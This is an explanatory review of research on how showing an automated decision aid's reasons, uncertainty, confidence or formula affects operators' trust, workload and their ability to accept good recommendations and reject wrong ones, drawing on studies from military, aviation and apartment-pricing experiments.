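Each level of situation awareness builds on the one before, but a display can leave a level out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its predicted result. They expected extra information to increase workload, because people have to read it, unless the system also saved them some mental work, such as estimating the chance of success.

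The aim is for operators to trust a system about as much as its reliability justifies, so the researchers did not expect transparency always to increase trust. A display that shows that a system is unreliable should lower trust in it.

### Correct acceptance and correct rejection

Appropriate reliance has two parts, so researchers need two rates to measure it. The correct acceptance rate, A, is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate, R, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. If a share w of all recommendations is wrong, and the operator who rejects one of these then makes the right choice, the overall share of right decisions is

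(1 − w)A + wR.

Suppose an aid is wrong in three of eight missions. An operator who always accepts its advice is right 62.5 per cent of the time but never rejects an error. An operator who accepts 70 per cent of the right recommendations and rejects half the wrong ones is also right 62.5 per cent of the time. The overall score does not show this difference, which matters a great deal if a wrong recommendation could kill someone.

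The two rates also show when an operator's judgement improves on simply accepting everything. The errors the operator catches have to outnumber the good recommendations they throw away:

wR > (1 − w)(1 − A).

If the aid is seldom wrong, an operator who rejects many good recommendations can therefore be worse than no reviewer. Chen and colleagues also list a case the formula leaves out, in which the operator rightly rejects a recommendation but replaces it with another wrong choice.

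### Planning missions for unmanned vehicles

The best evidence for showing reasons and uncertainty comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and an aid offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

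One display showed only the plans. A second added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and how well they could cover the area. The third also showed what was uncertain, using partly transparent symbols and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, reports the acceptance and rejection rates. The last two columns of the table are derived from these rates.

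| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | All decisions right | Judgement beats always accepting if the aid is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 30% of the time |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 16% of the time |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 12% of the time |

Giving reasons improved the rates of both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Adding statements about uncertainty raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points and made no significant difference to correct acceptances. If these statements had only made people suspicious of the aid, people would have rejected more of the good plans too. People may instead have used the statements to decide which parts of a plan to compare with the intelligence messages.

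The thresholds in the last column assume that people would behave the same with a more reliable aid. They would probably accept more of its recommendations, so the true thresholds may be lower. But even with the fullest display, a reviewer who behaved like these participants would reduce the number of right decisions if the aid were wrong only one time in 20.

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time with the fuller displays. But unlike many operators, their participants received information that the aid had not taken into account, which gave them a way to find out that a plan was wrong. Bhaskara also notes that the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was not. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a system gives false reasons or is wrong about its own uncertainty.

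Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified display that separated predictions from uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), participants again performed best when the display included uncertainty, and their workload did not rise. But they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, showing the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors helped people classify targets but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

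The statements in Stowers and colleagues' display included both what was uncertain and what the aid had assumed. According to one, the length of a search was uncertain, and the aid assumed the missing man would be found quickly. An operator with reason to expect a slow search could therefore reject the plan.

Showing uncertainty made no such difference in an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, in which people monitored a robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state best when the display included the robot's predictions, and adding uncertainty did not help further. They had no recommendation to accept or reject, so they had less use for information about how much to trust the robot.

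### Confidence that changes from case to case

A system can also show its uncertainty as a confidence level, which is its estimate of the chance that it is right in the present case. This differs from reliability, which is how often the system is right over the long run. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the example of satellite navigation, which could base its confidence on the number of satellites in contact, the strength of their signals and the age of its maps.

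Suppose an aid is right 70 per cent of the time overall and its operator is right 60 per cent of the time without it. An operator who knows only these figures should always follow the aid. But suppose the aid is right 95 per cent of the time in half of the cases, where it reports high confidence, and 45 per cent of the time in the other half, where it reports low confidence. An operator who follows the aid when its confidence is high and decides alone when it is low will be right 77.5 per cent of the time.

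If the confidence level were unrelated to accuracy, the same strategy would lower the score to 65 per cent, because the operator would ignore good advice half the time. Knowing the confidence level also doesn't help an operator who has no better alternative to the aid's low-confidence advice. For example, if the aid is right in 75 per cent of high-confidence cases and 65 per cent of low-confidence ones, an operator who is right 60 per cent of the time should follow it in both.

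McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the effect of showing pilots a decision aid's confidence level as it changed. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and respond to ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw a confidence level that the aid updated continually.

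Pilots who were shown updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer ice-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their initial response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the aid was right 70 per cent of the time overall, and pilots who knew only this figure made twice as many errors as those who saw the updates.

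These pilots could feel how the aircraft responded and try the opposite recovery if it got worse, so a drop in the system's confidence gave them a reason to do something they already could. The display also showed confidence levels for the previous four approaches, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this history from that of the current level.

It is less clear whether the confidence display took attention away from other work. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once in each session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter thought this showed that the confidence display added no burden. Price objects that a failure everyone missed cannot show whether one display took more attention than the other.

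Price's own experiment found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence. Participants used the aid to choose a prescription drug plan, which meant comparing many options on several features. Price tried several confidence displays, including faces whose expressions represented the level of confidence. No display changed people's trust, their reliance on the aid or the quality of their decisions compared with a group who saw no confidence level.

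People choosing a drug plan may have had no good alternative to the aid when its confidence was low, because working through the options alone was difficult. Price argues that more information cannot improve performance when a task already takes all of a person's attention. Price also describes an earlier study by Spain and Bliss in which people searched poor-quality images for a target, and looking at an image again is much easier than comparing insurance plans. Those people followed an aid more when its confidence was high and relied on their own judgement when it was low.

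### A reason, and a detail too many

More information about a system's reasoning does not steadily improve decisions. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city with an aid called RoboLeader. Map icons marked possible hazards, and a commander sent messages about whether each hazard was real or had cleared. Participants also watched the vehicles' cameras for threats and answered questions from their superiors.

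RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, and six were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

| Information shown | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of six | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 46% |
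| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 81% |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the report | 2.65 | 56% |

Eight people accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. The reasons probably helped because participants could compare them with the commander's messages. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of fog and the commander had said the fog was gone, they knew to stay on the original route. Bhaskara reports no difference between the groups in how often they rejected good recommendations, so the reasons did not simply make people more critical.

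Adding the age of the report removed most of this benefit. Ambiguity explains this better than the information overload Wright and colleagues had expected, because the addition was only a few words long and workload did not differ significantly between the groups. A report of fog from an hour ago might be recent enough to believe or old enough to ignore, and participants had no rule for deciding which. So one unclear detail can do harm, and a longer but clearer explanation might not have had the same effect.

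The group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but reported the least trust in RoboLeader. Choosing the display that people trusted most would therefore have led to worse decisions, which supports Chen and colleagues' warning against treating more trust as the goal.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about hazards on the proposed detour. Showing RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted its wrong recommendations. People who could compare both routes themselves had less need to know why RoboLeader preferred one. Individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment, and showing the age of the report again seemed to make decisions worse.

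These findings do not fit the claim in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) that operators' performance consistently improved as systems became more transparent. In Wright's first experiment, performance improved when the system gave a reason, but worsened when transparency increased further. Bhaskara describes a similar reversal in an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which people planning routes for a team of soldiers and a robot used more fuel when the display added predictions to the reasons.

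### Seeing the formula

The systems in these experiments gave a reason for each recommendation. A designer can instead show how the whole model works, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did in four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a few features. In its simplest version, the model's price was

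a constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

Some people saw this formula, and others saw only the resulting price. Some also saw a version with eight features. The prices were the same in each case except for one unusual apartment, so almost any difference in people's decisions had to come from what they saw of the model.

People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's prices. But on ordinary apartments they followed those prices no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

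To test whether people could spot errors, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them in a one-bedroom home. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula could have worked out why the price was too high, but they stayed closer to that price than people who did not see the formula.

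Seeing the formula did no such harm in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment before they saw the model. Perhaps they noticed the odd layout when they had nothing else to look at. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price before giving their own. Those who knew the formula guessed higher for the unusual apartment, and may then have stuck too closely to that guess.

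The fourth experiment removed that guess, and the formula still made people worse at correcting the error, so the guess cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and among these participants, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This suggests that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

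A warning like this is short and tells people where to look, but giving one requires knowing which cases are unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to detect them. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing the model's. Another of their suggestions, which they had not tested, is to hide the formula until someone asks for it.

The study tested only members of the public and one type of model, and specialists might use a formula better. The researchers needed the formula to design their test, because they could see from it that extra bathrooms would make the model predict badly. A visible model can therefore help a developer who has time to look for weaknesses, even if it distracts a user who has to judge one case after another.

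### Less checking and less sense of control

A display can change how people work without making their decisions more accurate. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants used an imperfect aid to choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission. They could check its advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. Some decisions had more money at stake than others.

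Greater transparency led people to check less and removed the extra time they otherwise took over high-stakes decisions. Their accuracy and workload did not change, so Loft and colleagues consider the faster decisions and reduced checking a benefit.

Whether it would help elsewhere depends on which errors the checks could have caught. Like the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty, an aid's reasons may come from the same faulty data as its advice. An operator who reads them instead of checking could then miss an error that a separate calculation would reveal. However, the participants checked more on high-stakes decisions and were more likely to reject wrong advice.

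Detailed reasons may also make people feel that a decision is less their own. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) asked 557 undergraduates, mostly business students, to make a series of decisions on matters such as hiring and budgets. An AI system recommended an option and gave either a brief statement or six to eight points of explanation. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I have enough authority over this decision".

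On a scale from 1 to 5, people's sense of autonomy averaged 3.73 in the group given detailed reasons and 3.84 in the group given brief statements. The difference is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the second group would give a higher rating than one from the first about 55 per cent of the time. People's general views on working with AI did not differ between the groups.

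The experiment did not measure how good people's decisions were. Feeling more autonomy does not imply deciding better, since a person can feel fully in charge while ignoring good advice and may reasonably feel less so when following it. Students who scored high on openness to experience felt slightly more autonomy when given detailed reasons, and Margondai and colleagues propose adapting explanations to personality. But they compared five personality traits as well as age and gender, so some of the differences between groups are likely to be due to chance.

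### Why the results differ

Bhaskara's review of five early studies found that showing the system's reasons generally improved performance, while adding further information sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Results for trust and ease of use were inconsistent. In Sargent and colleagues' broader meta-analysis, accuracy rose on average, and so did dependence on the automation.

An average gain in accuracy does not show that people became better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose that an explanation is merely persuasive, and makes people x percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Correct acceptances rise by x and correct rejections fall by x, so the overall share of right decisions changes by

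(1 − w)x − wx = (1 − 2w)x.

This improves decisions overall whenever the aid is right more than half the time. If an explanation raises acceptance by 10 points and the aid is wrong in 10% of cases, the share of correct decisions rises by 8 points, although people catch fewer of the aid's errors. If the aid is wrong in three cases out of eight, the share rises by only 2.5 points.

Margondai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. The explanations did not improve the combined performance of person and system. Learning why an aid might err had a similar effect on the students who searched for camouflaged soldiers.

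A study can detect this problem only if the aid is wrong often enough, and many experiments include few errors. Each participant in Mercado and colleagues' experiment saw three wrong recommendations with each display, so the share they rejected could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. Averages over many participants are more precise, but they are little help in explaining why a particular person missed an error. The apartment experiments relied on one or two unusual cases. An aid that is wrong a third of the time gives researchers enough errors to analyse but, like repeated staged failures, may make people unusually alert.

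What the explanations said probably accounts for more of the disagreement than how long they were. Wright's participants could compare "dense fog" with a message from their commander, and Mercado's could compare a stated uncertainty with new intelligence, so both groups had something specific to check. A price per bathroom describes the model correctly but does not draw attention to a strange apartment. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) found that explanations describing a situation had a more positive impact on participants than those telling them what to do. This fits Sarter and Schroeder's preference for status displays over commands.

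Participants also differed in expertise. The instructor pilots could judge from experience whether a recovery was working, whereas most of the students and online participants had learned their task that day. But expertise in the task does not guarantee that people can use an explanation. The clinicians in the 2023 *JAMA* experiment were little better at resisting a biased model when they could see what had influenced its output.

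Time may matter as much as expertise. In Wright and colleagues' experiments, the simulation paused when a participant acknowledged a recommendation and resumed once they had decided, so they had time to read the reason and think about it. Chen and colleagues suggested that hurried operators need only the proposed action and its predicted result. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this suggestion, or tested whether time pressure would cancel the benefits of transparency.
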